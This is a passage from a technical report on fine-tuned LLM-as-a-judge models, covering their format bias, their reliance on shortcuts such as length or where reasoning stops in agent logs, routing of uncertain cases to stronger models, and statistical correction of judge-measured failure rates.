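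The judges handled new response pairs better than a new format. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM, and Auto-J did better than PandaLM. But JudgeLM and PandaLM had correlations of only about 0.4 when scoring single responses, and Prometheus did worse than random guessing when comparing two. Its accuracy rose to between 45% and 54% when it scored each response separately, as in training, and the scores were then compared. Some of the remaining errors may be false ties, since the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and two responses can easily get the same one.

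Auto-J had the best results outside its own test and was the only one of the four trained on both formats. It is also larger than the JudgeLM and PandaLM versions tested, so its more varied training may not fully explain its results. On MT-Bench, which consists of multi-turn conversations, the four judges scored only 49% to 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

Zhu and colleagues had already found a milder form of this problem, which they call format bias, in JudgeLM. When they trained the judge without reference answers, it agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.9% of pairs. Adding reference answers at test time lowered agreement to 73.1%, although a judge trained with references reached 80.2%. Training with references and testing without them did almost no harm. Training on a mixture of the two formats fixed this weakness, giving 76.9% agreement without references and 80.4% with them.

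### Misleading pairs and yes/no questions

Each pair in LLMBar's four adversarial sets has a correct response and a wrong one that looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The four fine-tuned judges picked the correct response in 17% to 47% of cases across the judges and sets, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. Picking one of the two at random would give 50%. The prompts let a judge score the responses equally or call a tie, which may account for part of the shortfall, but the lowest scores suggest that the judges often preferred the wrong response. Even on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the fine-tuned judges scored only 53% to 70%, against 93.5% for GPT-4.

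HaluEval and ToxicChat come closest to the yes/no verdicts this report covers. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether a text contains invented content, and in ToxicChat, whether a conversation is toxic. Huang and colleagues had Auto-J and Prometheus score each item, then turned the scores into two classes with a threshold chosen by grid search. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | HaluEval: answers | HaluEval: summaries | HaluEval: dialogue | ToxicChat |
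|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 87.4 |
| Prometheus-7B | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 |

Prometheus scored below 50% on answers and summaries, so always giving the more common label would have scored higher. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain this, because the test included a search for a good one. On ToxicChat, where most items are harmless, Auto-J had an F1 of 52 and Prometheus 58, compared with 81 for GPT-3.5 and 83 for GPT-4.

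Zhu and colleagues report a better result for a larger judge, their 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 60.3, almost the same as GPT-4 (60.9) and OpenAI's moderation service (61.4). But they tested GPT-4 with JudgeLM's template and threshold, which may have lowered its score. JudgeLM's accuracy of 89.7% is only slightly above what a program would score by always outputting "harmless". The published precision and recall imply that about 13% of the items were toxic, so that program would have scored about 87%.

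### Does fine-tuning turn a judge into a classifier?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which fits the training labels but no longer follows instructions. As part of their evidence, they compared each judge's original prompt for HaluEval and ToxicChat with one that named the criterion, such as factuality. If the judges were still following instructions, the new prompt should have improved their results, but it made all eight worse, by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

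On SALAD-Bench, where the task is to pick the safer of two responses, naming the criterion in the prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 72% to 87%. Auto-J had evidently kept some ability to follow instructions, at least in a format it knew. However, a judge that can't recognise an invented fact won't do better when prompted to look for one.

Examples in the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. These drops are not strong evidence that JudgeLM could no longer handle an unfamiliar prompt, because examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, and hardly affected PandaLM. The comparisons on legal text also showed that prompts with examples often fail in models not trained as judges.

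When prompted to explain before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their usual format, so their accuracy changed by less than one point. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 3 points on one test and 6 on the other.

Huang and colleagues then trained new judges on the same data as the published ones. One was a Vicuna model that generated its verdict, another was a Vicuna model with a classification head, and the third was DeBERTa, a text encoder about one twentieth of Vicuna's size. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. The researchers also compared the models' verdicts by treating one model's verdicts as the labels for another's. The F1 score between the generating Vicuna and DeBERTa was 83, but the score between each of them and GPT-4 was 65.

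That agreement is limited evidence on its own, because models trained on the same labels would also agree if they had all learned to judge well. But Vicuna had an F1 of 72 against GPT-4's labels and DeBERTa had 68, both lower than the two models' agreement with each other, so they must have differed from the labels on many of the same examples. They may have learned the same shortcuts, or the labels may have contained random errors that both models did not learn to reproduce.

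The result shows that a judge's own test set can be a poor guide to its general ability. If a small encoder that can't follow instructions does as well as a 7-billion-parameter model, the test doesn't measure what the larger model could add. The judges in question were trained with one template, in one format and on one teacher's labels, so the result doesn't show that more varied training would have the same effect.

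### What the models could do before training

To find out whether fine-tuning damaged a judge, researchers need to test the same model before and after training. Comparing the judge with GPT-4 can't show this, because the original model may never have had the ability the judge lacks. For example, before training, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a readable pair of scores for 77% of the questions in JudgeLM's test, so it had little judging ability to lose.

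In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tested fine-tuned judges that give scores from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. They fine-tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, on Prometheus's training data and translations of it. They tested the judges on RECON, which GPT-4o generated by a procedure similar to the one used for the training data, and on FLASK, which has human scores. The table gives the English results as Pearson correlations.

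| Judge | RECON (similar to the training data) | FLASK (different) |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B, untrained | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning helped both models on the kind of material they were trained on. On FLASK, it helped the small model but made the large one worse, in Spanish and Basque as well as English. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports a correlation of 0.52 on English FLASK for the 70B model before fine-tuning, which would nearly halve the loss. After fine-tuning, the large model also gave too many scores of 5. Its agreement with people improved on conciseness and readability but fell on logical correctness, factuality and harmlessness.

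Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that a large model without fine-tuning is preferable when the only training data comes from a different domain. That advice is sound for a team that can run a 70-billion-parameter model. A team limited to 8 billion parameters would still have gained from fine-tuning, although a correlation of 0.39 is low. Despite the better correlation, the fine-tuned 8B model's scores were further from the human scores in English and Spanish, so a team would need to set a new threshold to turn them into yes/no verdicts.

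In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) also found that the stronger model lost more accuracy. They trained two models only to score single responses and then tested them on comparing pairs. The accuracy of Mistral-7B barely changed, from 64.1% to 64.8%, but that of the larger Mixtral-8x7B fell from 74.6% to 64.4%. Small models have improved a great deal since Mistral-7B, so this kind of training may lower the accuracy of a current 8-billion-parameter judge even though it did not lower Mistral-7B's.

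In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on six sets of mostly yes/no questions about images, covering safety, visual quality and whether an image matches its description. They then asked it to choose between two images. The scores below are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Training | Unsafe images, yes/no | Choosing the safer image | Choosing the better match |
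|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best result on the familiar yes/no safety task and by far the worst when the same question required choosing between two images. Training on six datasets didn't prevent this, because the format hardly varied. The judge trained with reinforcement learning, which wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for a correct verdict, transferred well. Wu and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the written reasoning may explain it instead.

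A team can often avoid the problem by keeping the format the judge was trained on. For example, to compare two summaries with a yes/no judge, it can ask about each one separately and compare the log-odds. The same approach recovered some of Prometheus's accuracy on pairs.

Fine-tuning on one dataset sometimes improves results on another. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter vision model fine-tuned on the verdicts from one multilingual benchmark did 14% better on another than the same model did with a direct prompt and no fine-tuning. Asking the model to reason first, without fine-tuning, produced only part of that improvement.

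### Training on more tasks and formats

If narrow training is the problem, broader training is the obvious remedy. Kim and colleagues built Prometheus 2 to handle both scores and pairs. They trained one copy of a model on 100,000 scored responses and another on 200,000 pairs, then combined the weights of the two copies. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{scores}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairs}}$$

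The final models use a variant of this formula. The table compares merging with other ways of training Mixtral-8x7B. The scoring column gives the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and the pairs column gives the average accuracy against human choices on three other benchmarks.

| Training of Mixtral-8x7B | Scoring | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 74.6% |
| Scores only | 0.63 | 64.4% |
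| Pairs only | not tested | 75.4% |
| Scores and pairs together | 0.60 | 75.3% |
| Separate training, then merging | 0.67 | 79.2% |

Training on both formats together prevented the collapse on pairs but was slightly worse than specialised training at scoring. Merging was best at both. The 7-billion-parameter version also did best with merging, though on pairs it beat joint training by only 0.4 points. Merging two copies trained on the same format didn't help, so the benefit came from combining formats.

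Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 handles only two formats, scores from 1 to 5 and choices between two responses, and that open models lose flexibility when trained on one or two formats. Biskupski and Kleber's yes/no tests, described earlier, are consistent with this, since Prometheus 2 did worse there than a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned as a judge. Prometheus 2 also compares less well with a newer commercial model on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In Zubiaga and colleagues' English tests, it had a correlation of 0.83 on RECON, against 0.84 for GPT-5.2, but only 0.48 on FLASK, against 0.68 for GPT-5.2.

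Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, varied the instructions instead of the format. To train their RISE-Judge models, they had GPT-4o rewrite the judging prompt many times, changing the language, the criteria and the required output. They also mixed in about one ordinary conversation for every four judging examples so that the model would keep its other abilities. They first used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation on harder cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently.

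On RewardBench, a collection of pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 88.2% and the 32-billion-parameter version 92.7%. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 87.0% and GPT-4o 86.7%. The larger judge gave similar results with three prompts, one in English and two in Chinese. It also averaged 83.4 on seven tests of general ability, compared with 83.1 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, so training a judge doesn't have to damage the model's other abilities.

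It is less clear which part of the recipe produced the improvement, because Yu and colleagues report no version trained without the ordinary conversations. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 87.7%, so most of the improvement depended on the second stage. RewardBench also uses the same pairwise format as the training data. Yu and colleagues say that their judge is still not consistently accurate on open-ended questions or when judging a single output, as a yes/no judge must.

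A broader judge does not always score higher. Zhu and colleagues report that the narrower JudgeLM-7B scored 78.5% on RewardBench, while the two Prometheus 2 models scored 72.5% and 75.3%. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the format problem more directly by training a judge to give consistent verdicts on single outputs and pairs. It reports better agreement and F1 in several settings. For a team with one yes/no task, however, training a judge on the team's own format and labelling rule is a more direct solution than looking for a general-purpose judge.

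### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the fine-tuned judge but passing its least certain cases to GPT-4. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the judge spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the judge's output and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. For a one-word verdict that can only be "yes" or "no", a P(yes) of 0.99 gives an entropy of 0.06, a P(yes) of 0.80 gives 0.50, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.69. Huang and colleagues also subtract the original model's entropy to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning.

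The table shows the scores when GPT-4 replaced JudgeLM on the half of the cases where JudgeLM's confidence was lowest. The column for a random half is the average of the two models' scores, which is the score to expect if the cases were chosen without regard to confidence.

| Test set | JudgeLM alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Least certain half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
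| PandaLM | 68.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J | 45.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 56.9% |

The combined system came close to GPT-4 at half the API cost. Much of the improvement came from using GPT-4 for half of the cases, and choosing those cases by confidence added 1 to 3 points.

Huang and colleagues report a larger benefit on SALAD-Bench, but their figures are inconsistent. Auto-J was right on 82.1% of the half where it was most certain. Even if GPT-4 had judged the other half perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been 91.0%, but the paper reports 93.9%.

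Subtracting the original model's entropy may not be worthwhile, since it means running a second model on every case. On the half of its own test that JudgeLM was most certain about, its accuracy was 89.4% with plain entropy and 88.7% with the subtraction. On the equivalent half of PandaLM's test, the figures were 78.0% and 79.8%. A yes/no judge can use an even simpler measure of certainty, the distance of its log-odds from the threshold.

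At the prices given earlier, judging a million outputs with Qwen 3 8B and sending half of them to Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about 2,700 dollars, compared with 5,000 dollars for using Opus for all of them. Sending a tenth to Opus would reduce the total to about 700 dollars. A team that chose a local judge for privacy would need a larger local model or a person to judge the uncertain cases.

The method also depends on the judge being uncertain when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where a judge may confidently prefer the more polished response. Before relying on the method for a new task, a team should label some of the cases the judge is most certain about. If the judge is wrong on many of them, forwarding only the uncertain cases will leave those errors in place.

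## Experiments that alter the input to see what a judge relies on

Even with a source-grouped split, a judge can rely on a cue that works across passages. Suppose the unfaithful summaries in the 600-summary example are usually the longer ones. A judge that flagged long summaries would score well on passages it had never seen, without comparing any claims with the passage. To find out whether a judge does this, a team has to change the suspected cue, keep everything that determines the label the same, and see whether the verdicts change.

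### Judges that learned where the text stopped

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) ran such an experiment on judges of AI agents. They used 311 logs of an agent doing household tasks in a text-based game, such as putting a cellphone in a desk. Each log has 30 steps, and the benchmark's creators deliberately caused an error in one of them. The judge has to identify that step, choosing among 30 options instead of giving a yes/no verdict.

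The creators caused each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the agent continue. The agent normally writes a short reason for each action, but the logs contain no reasons after the error. The faulty step is therefore the last one with a reason in 310 of the 311 logs, and a program can find it by checking where the reasons stop, without using what the text says.

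Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, each with two random seeds, and kept all logs of the same task in one fold. They then had another model write a plausible reason for every step after the error, without moving the error itself, and tested the judges again. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each judge named the right step, with results from both seeds for the tuned judges.

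| Change to the log | Tuned 1.5B | Tuned 8B | Untrained 8B | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0, 99.7 | 99.7, 99.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 |
| Task-related reasons after the error | 2.3, 0.6 | 64.0, 68.8 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| Generic sentence after the error | 70.4, 40.5 | 86.5, 98.4 | 50.5 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Generic sentence before the error | not tested, 100.0 | not tested, 99.7 | 53.1 | not tested | not tested |

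The task-related reasons lowered the tuned judges' scores by 31 to 99 percentage points and the untrained judges' scores by at most 9. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had scored only 5.5% before training, so it had apparently learned little except the shortcut. The tuned 8-billion-parameter judge still scored higher than its untrained version on the altered logs, so it had also learned something besides the shortcut, though this could be another cue.

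Several controls test whether extra text alone confuses a tuned judge. One places the generic sentence before the error, which makes the log longer and stranger but does not change where the reasons stop. The second 1.5B judge lost no points with the sentence there, but lost 59 when it came after the error. This control is less informative for the 8B judge with the same seed, which lost only 1 point with either placement.

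Xu and Gao also tested a word-count classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't detect where the reasons stop. It lost 9 points on the logs with task-related reasons, which suggests that the wording of the new text accounts for only a small part of the tuned judges' losses. Rewording the error step made almost no difference to any judge, but the word-count classifier still detected 273 of 285 reworded errors, so the rewording left most of the wording cue intact.

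The tuned judges moved at most 26 of 310 answers to the new last step with a reason. Most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed this problem, so a team also needs to measure the loss of accuracy.

All of these logs come from one agent system and one way of causing errors, so the size of the losses may differ for other judges. But the experiment shows that near-perfect scores on properly grouped folds can depend on an accident of the dataset's construction.

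### Predicting the labels without the passage

Xu and Gao propose four tests for such problems that a team can adapt to yes/no judges. The simplest is a partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees too little of the input to do the task properly. For example, a classifier that reads only a summary can't check whether it is faithful to the source passage. If the classifier still predicts the labels well, a judge's good score doesn't show that it compared the two texts.

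Suppose 105 of the 150 unfaithful summaries and 90 of the 450 faithful ones have more than 120 words. Flagging every summary above that length as unfaithful gives a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 80% and a balanced accuracy of 75%, close to Judge A's 77%. As with any threshold, the team should choose the cut-off on the training folds. Length is only one possible cue, so the team can then try a classifier that uses counts of individual words. On the agent logs, the classifier based on such counts found the faulty step in all 311 cases.

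Public datasets have similar problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained classifiers on surface features, such as length and punctuation, of four sets of paired responses. The classifiers picked the preferred response in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from benefiting by choosing the longer response, but this made the shorter one correct in 60% of pairs.

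### Changing the length

A successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but the judge may not use it. Even a correlation between length and a judge's behaviour can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), length and style were the best predictors of which texts two Gemma judges scored differently. But shortening 24 of the texts by about 30%, or removing their hedging and emphasis, hardly changed the gap between the judges' scores.

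To test whether Judge A relies on length, the team could lengthen short summaries by adding sentences that restate facts from the passage. These additions don't change the correct verdict, since under the strict rule a summary with an unsupported claim is still unfaithful. The team then compares the judge's log-odds and verdicts before and after the edit. As controls, it can paraphrase summaries without changing their length, and run the untrained model on all the edited summaries. If only Judge A flags many more faithful summaries after lengthening, and paraphrasing has no such effect, Judge A has probably learned to use length.

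Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added random sentences from the source document to unfaithful summaries. They tested six automatic measures of faithfulness, including three small fine-tuned models. For most of the measures, the added sentences raised the score, often by as much as correcting the error did. This may be because some measures combine scores for separate sentences, so true sentences dilute the effect of a false one. A prompted GPT-4o-mini mostly avoided this mistake. The measures gave graded scores rather than yes/no verdicts.

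Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter responses also depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five large untrained judges on pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Other pairs presented the same content as plain text and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The table gives the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer or formatted version minus the share where it preferred the other.

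| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges' preference for formatted text doesn't seem to be explained by easier reading. On 30 sampled pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A similar preference in a yes/no judge would change only verdicts near the threshold. Small fine-tuned judges may behave differently, which is a reason to test them directly instead of assuming they share this bias.

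A judge that always outputs "faithful" would pass every test made of harmless edits, so the team also needs small edits that make a faithful summary unfaithful, such as changing "may" to "will". Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on seven judges that graded whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, such as reordering clauses. With those cut-offs, the verdict changed after only 32% of the edits that made a claim too strong or too broad. The rate was 45% for strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", but only 21% for removed hedges.

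### Scoring the judge where length misleads

The length rule gets 135 of the 600 summaries wrong: the 45 short unfaithful ones and the 90 long faithful ones. Xu and Gao call a judge's accuracy on the cases the rule gets wrong its residual accuracy. The next table shows two invented judges with the same overall confusion matrix as Judge A, one that relies on length and one that ignores it.

| Summaries flagged as unfaithful | Judge that relies on length | Judge that ignores length |
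|---|---|---|
| Of 105 long unfaithful | 84 | 63 |
| Of 45 short unfaithful | 6 | 27 |
| Of 90 long faithful | 27 | 6 |
| Of 360 short faithful | 3 | 24 |
| Accuracy on all 600 | 85% | 85% |
| Residual accuracy (135 cases) | 51% | 82% |

No measure from the overall confusion matrix can distinguish these judges, but residual accuracy can. It should not replace the overall score, though, because it leaves out the cases that the rule gets right and the judge gets wrong. If $G$ is the share of all summaries that only the judge gets right and $L$ the share that only the rule gets right, then

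$$\text{accuracy of judge} - \text{accuracy of rule} = G - L$$

The judge that relies on length gets 69 summaries right that the rule gets wrong, and gets 24 wrong that the rule gets right. For the other judge, these counts are 111 and 66. Both judges therefore get 45 more summaries right than the rule, which puts them 7.5 points above its 77.5%.

Low residual accuracy can also come from wrong labels. Ramprasad and Wallace found that all six measures did worse on summaries where a classifier using only surface features was confidently wrong. Labelling errors are probably more common in such cases, and they would lower even a perfect judge's score. These 135 summaries are worth rereading before concluding that the judge is at fault.

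With more data, a team can report the judge's performance separately for several length groups. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a judge that classifies text as grounded or invented. The judge's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97 in the four length quartiles and 0.80 in the longest tenth. The base rate ranged from 45% to 70% across length groups, so plain accuracy would have been hard to compare.

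### Changing the mix of cases or the measure

The two invented judges have the same accuracy only because unfaithful summaries are often long and faithful ones rarely are. If a new generator wrote long and short summaries equally often, regardless of faithfulness, and the judges' error rates in each of the four groups stayed the same, the judge that ignores length would still be 85% accurate. The judge that relies on length would fall to 75%, no better than always answering "faithful". If every unfaithful summary were long and every faithful one short, the judge that relies on length would be the more accurate of the two, at 94%. A team can calculate these figures from its existing verdicts by reweighting the four groups.

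Xu and Gao found a real tie of this kind on another benchmark of agent errors, where a word-count classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier was 18 points better on errors that researchers had caused deliberately, and GPT-4.1 was 35 points better on natural ones. The totals matched because two thirds of the errors happened to be deliberate. For judges of text and images, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports accuracy above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised this share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

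The choice of measure can also hide the difference between a judge and a fixed strategy. On a third benchmark, judges had to name all the agents responsible for a failure. Blaming every agent gave an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Changing the answer format

A judge's verdict can also depend on the answer format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two answers agree if only ratings above 3 count as similar, but a user who counts a 3 as similar would get opposite verdicts from the two formats.

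To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal parts of five models affected the answer in each format. They found that both formats used the same group of parts in the middle and later layers, then different parts near the output. They think the shared group forms the judgement and the parts near the output turn it into a word or a number.

They then copied the activity of the shared parts from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a yes/no prompt that would normally lead to "No". If the shared parts carry the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks and in 66% on the fifth. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed in at most 25% of cases on any task, and results for the other three models varied widely between tasks. Feldhus and colleagues mainly attribute these failures to the format-specific parts,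 but acknowledge that the "shared" activity may differ between formats. The explanation is therefore well supported in Qwen2.5-7B but less certain in the other models.

A team can guard against format effects without looking inside the model by testing the judge in the format it will use and setting a separate threshold for each format. Feldhus and colleagues didn't test JSON, which many small models failed to produce in Biskupski and Kleber's study. To see whether JSON changes the verdicts as well as making some unreadable, a team can run the judge on the same labelled summaries twice, once with JSON answers and once with one-word answers, and compare the two confusion matrices.

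### When length is a legitimate clue

Longer outputs often contain more errors. If each sentence independently has a 3% chance of being unsupported, a 5-sentence summary has a 14% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence, and a 15-sentence one has a 37% chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's rate of invented content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. For AI descriptions of chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) found that length alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.84. Adding other information, such as the model's confidence, raised the AUC only to 0.86.

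Whether a judge should use length therefore depends on the purpose. Length is useful for choosing which summaries people should recheck first, and measuring it takes almost no computation. It is a poor basis for comparing generators, because the judge would penalise one that writes long but faithful summaries. The invented judge that relies on length wrongly flags 30% of long faithful summaries but fewer than 1% of short ones. Length can justify some suspicion of a single summary, but a judge has to check the passage to determine whether a claim has support.

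A cue is direct evidence if changing it would change the correct label. This can be hard to decide for the wording of the agent logs. In one log, the agent reasons that it can use a CD in place of a cellphone, and a careful reader can see the mistake from that step alone. In another, it claims to have found a book, but only the earlier steps show that this is wrong. The word-count classifier identified both errors. Xu and Gao can't tell how much it relied on plainly stated mistakes and how much on traces of how the errors were caused. The point where the reasons stop is easier to rule out as direct evidence, since it has nothing to do with the mistake.

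If length is a shortcut for the purpose at hand, the team can add short unfaithful and long faithful summaries to the training data, or drop examples until length no longer predicts the label. But balancing one cue can create another. *JudgeSense* (2026) selected pairs so that the longer response won exactly half the time. In an early version, annotators had agreed unanimously on 16% of the pairs in one half and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at deciding close pairs would have looked biased towards one length.

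### Whether the altered inputs are natural

An edit can change more than the researchers intend. Chen and colleagues had three people check whether edits meant to be harmless preserved the meaning. The checkers agreed that they did for at least 97% of changes to format, tone or word order, but for only 69% of padded sentences and 40% of sentences with added explanation. Some of the padding consisted of phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Chen and colleagues left both padding and added explanation out of the final test. Length is therefore one of the harder cues to change without altering the meaning, and people need to check a sample of edited summaries before counting a changed verdict as the judge's mistake.

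Edited text can also be unlike anything the judge will be given in use. Xu and Gao's added reasons passed a human check in 71 of 72 cases, and the untrained judges handled them fairly well, so the logs were still readable. But the tuned judges' training had included no logs in which the reasons continued after the error. Their performance dropped partly because of this narrow training, and a judge trained on a mixture of logs might not have learned the shortcut.

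A team can rely less on artificial edits by looking for natural cases. Some of the 100 passages will have both a short unfaithful summary and a long faithful one, and a judge that compares claims with the passage should score the faithful one higher. If there are too few such pairs, the team can have its generators write a short and a long summary of the same passages and label those. This takes more work than editing existing summaries, but it tests the judge on the kind of text it will judge in use.

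## Judges in use: estimating failure rates and training other models

Teams mostly use a judge's verdicts to measure how often a generator fails, or to train another model to fail less often. In both uses, even a modest error rate in the judge can lead to a seriously wrong result.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

The share of outputs that a judge flags includes its false alarms and leaves out its misses. Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 new summaries as unfaithful. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.85, the true share is

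$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.30 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = 0.20$$

A fifth of the texts are unfaithful. The judge catches 90% of these, which is 18% of all texts, and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, which is another 12%, so it flags 30% in total. With these error rates, the flagged share is higher than the true share when the true share is below 60%, and lower when it is above 60%.

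This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, when epidemiologists used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and work out its margin of error. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a human-labelled sample, so the variance has three parts:

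$$\text{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the flagged share of $n$ judged outputs, $q_1$ is the sensitivity, measured on $m_1$ bad outputs, and $q_0$ is the specificity, measured on $m_0$ good ones. Suppose people labelled 200 summaries and found 40 unfaithful. The 95% margin is 6.5 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 13% to 27%. If both error rates were known exactly, the margin would be 1.2 points. Running the judge on more summaries would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

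The margin also depends on the mix of labels. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful summaries, it would grow to 7.7 points, because specificity affects the result more when most summaries are faithful. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to choose the mix.

The correction fails when one error rate is estimated from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

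The variance formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but summaries of the same passage are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this by resampling whole sources, here scientific papers. For each resample, it also draws new values for sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges. The judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether two comments on the same paper were similar. The correction still assumes that error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs hold for all 65,704 pairs.

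### Combining human labels with machine verdicts

If the 200 labelled summaries are a random sample, the team can also estimate the failure rate from them directly. In this example, the margin would be 5.5 points, narrower than the 6.5 points from the 10,000 corrected verdicts.

Lee and colleagues derive when the correction beats human labels alone. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% if half of the outputs are bad, 89% if a fifth are bad, and 96% if a twentieth are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

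Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it by how unusual the labelled sample looks to the judge:

$$\theta = \text{bad share in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged share overall} - \text{flagged share in sample})$$

Suppose people find 18% of the 200 summaries unfaithful, and the judge flags 28% of the sample but 30% of all summaries. The sample probably has a slightly lower share of unfaithful summaries than the full set, so the estimate should rise. With $\lambda = 1$, it becomes 20%. PPI++, a refinement, uses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, here about 0.57, which gives 19.1%.

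| Method, with 200 random labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±6.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
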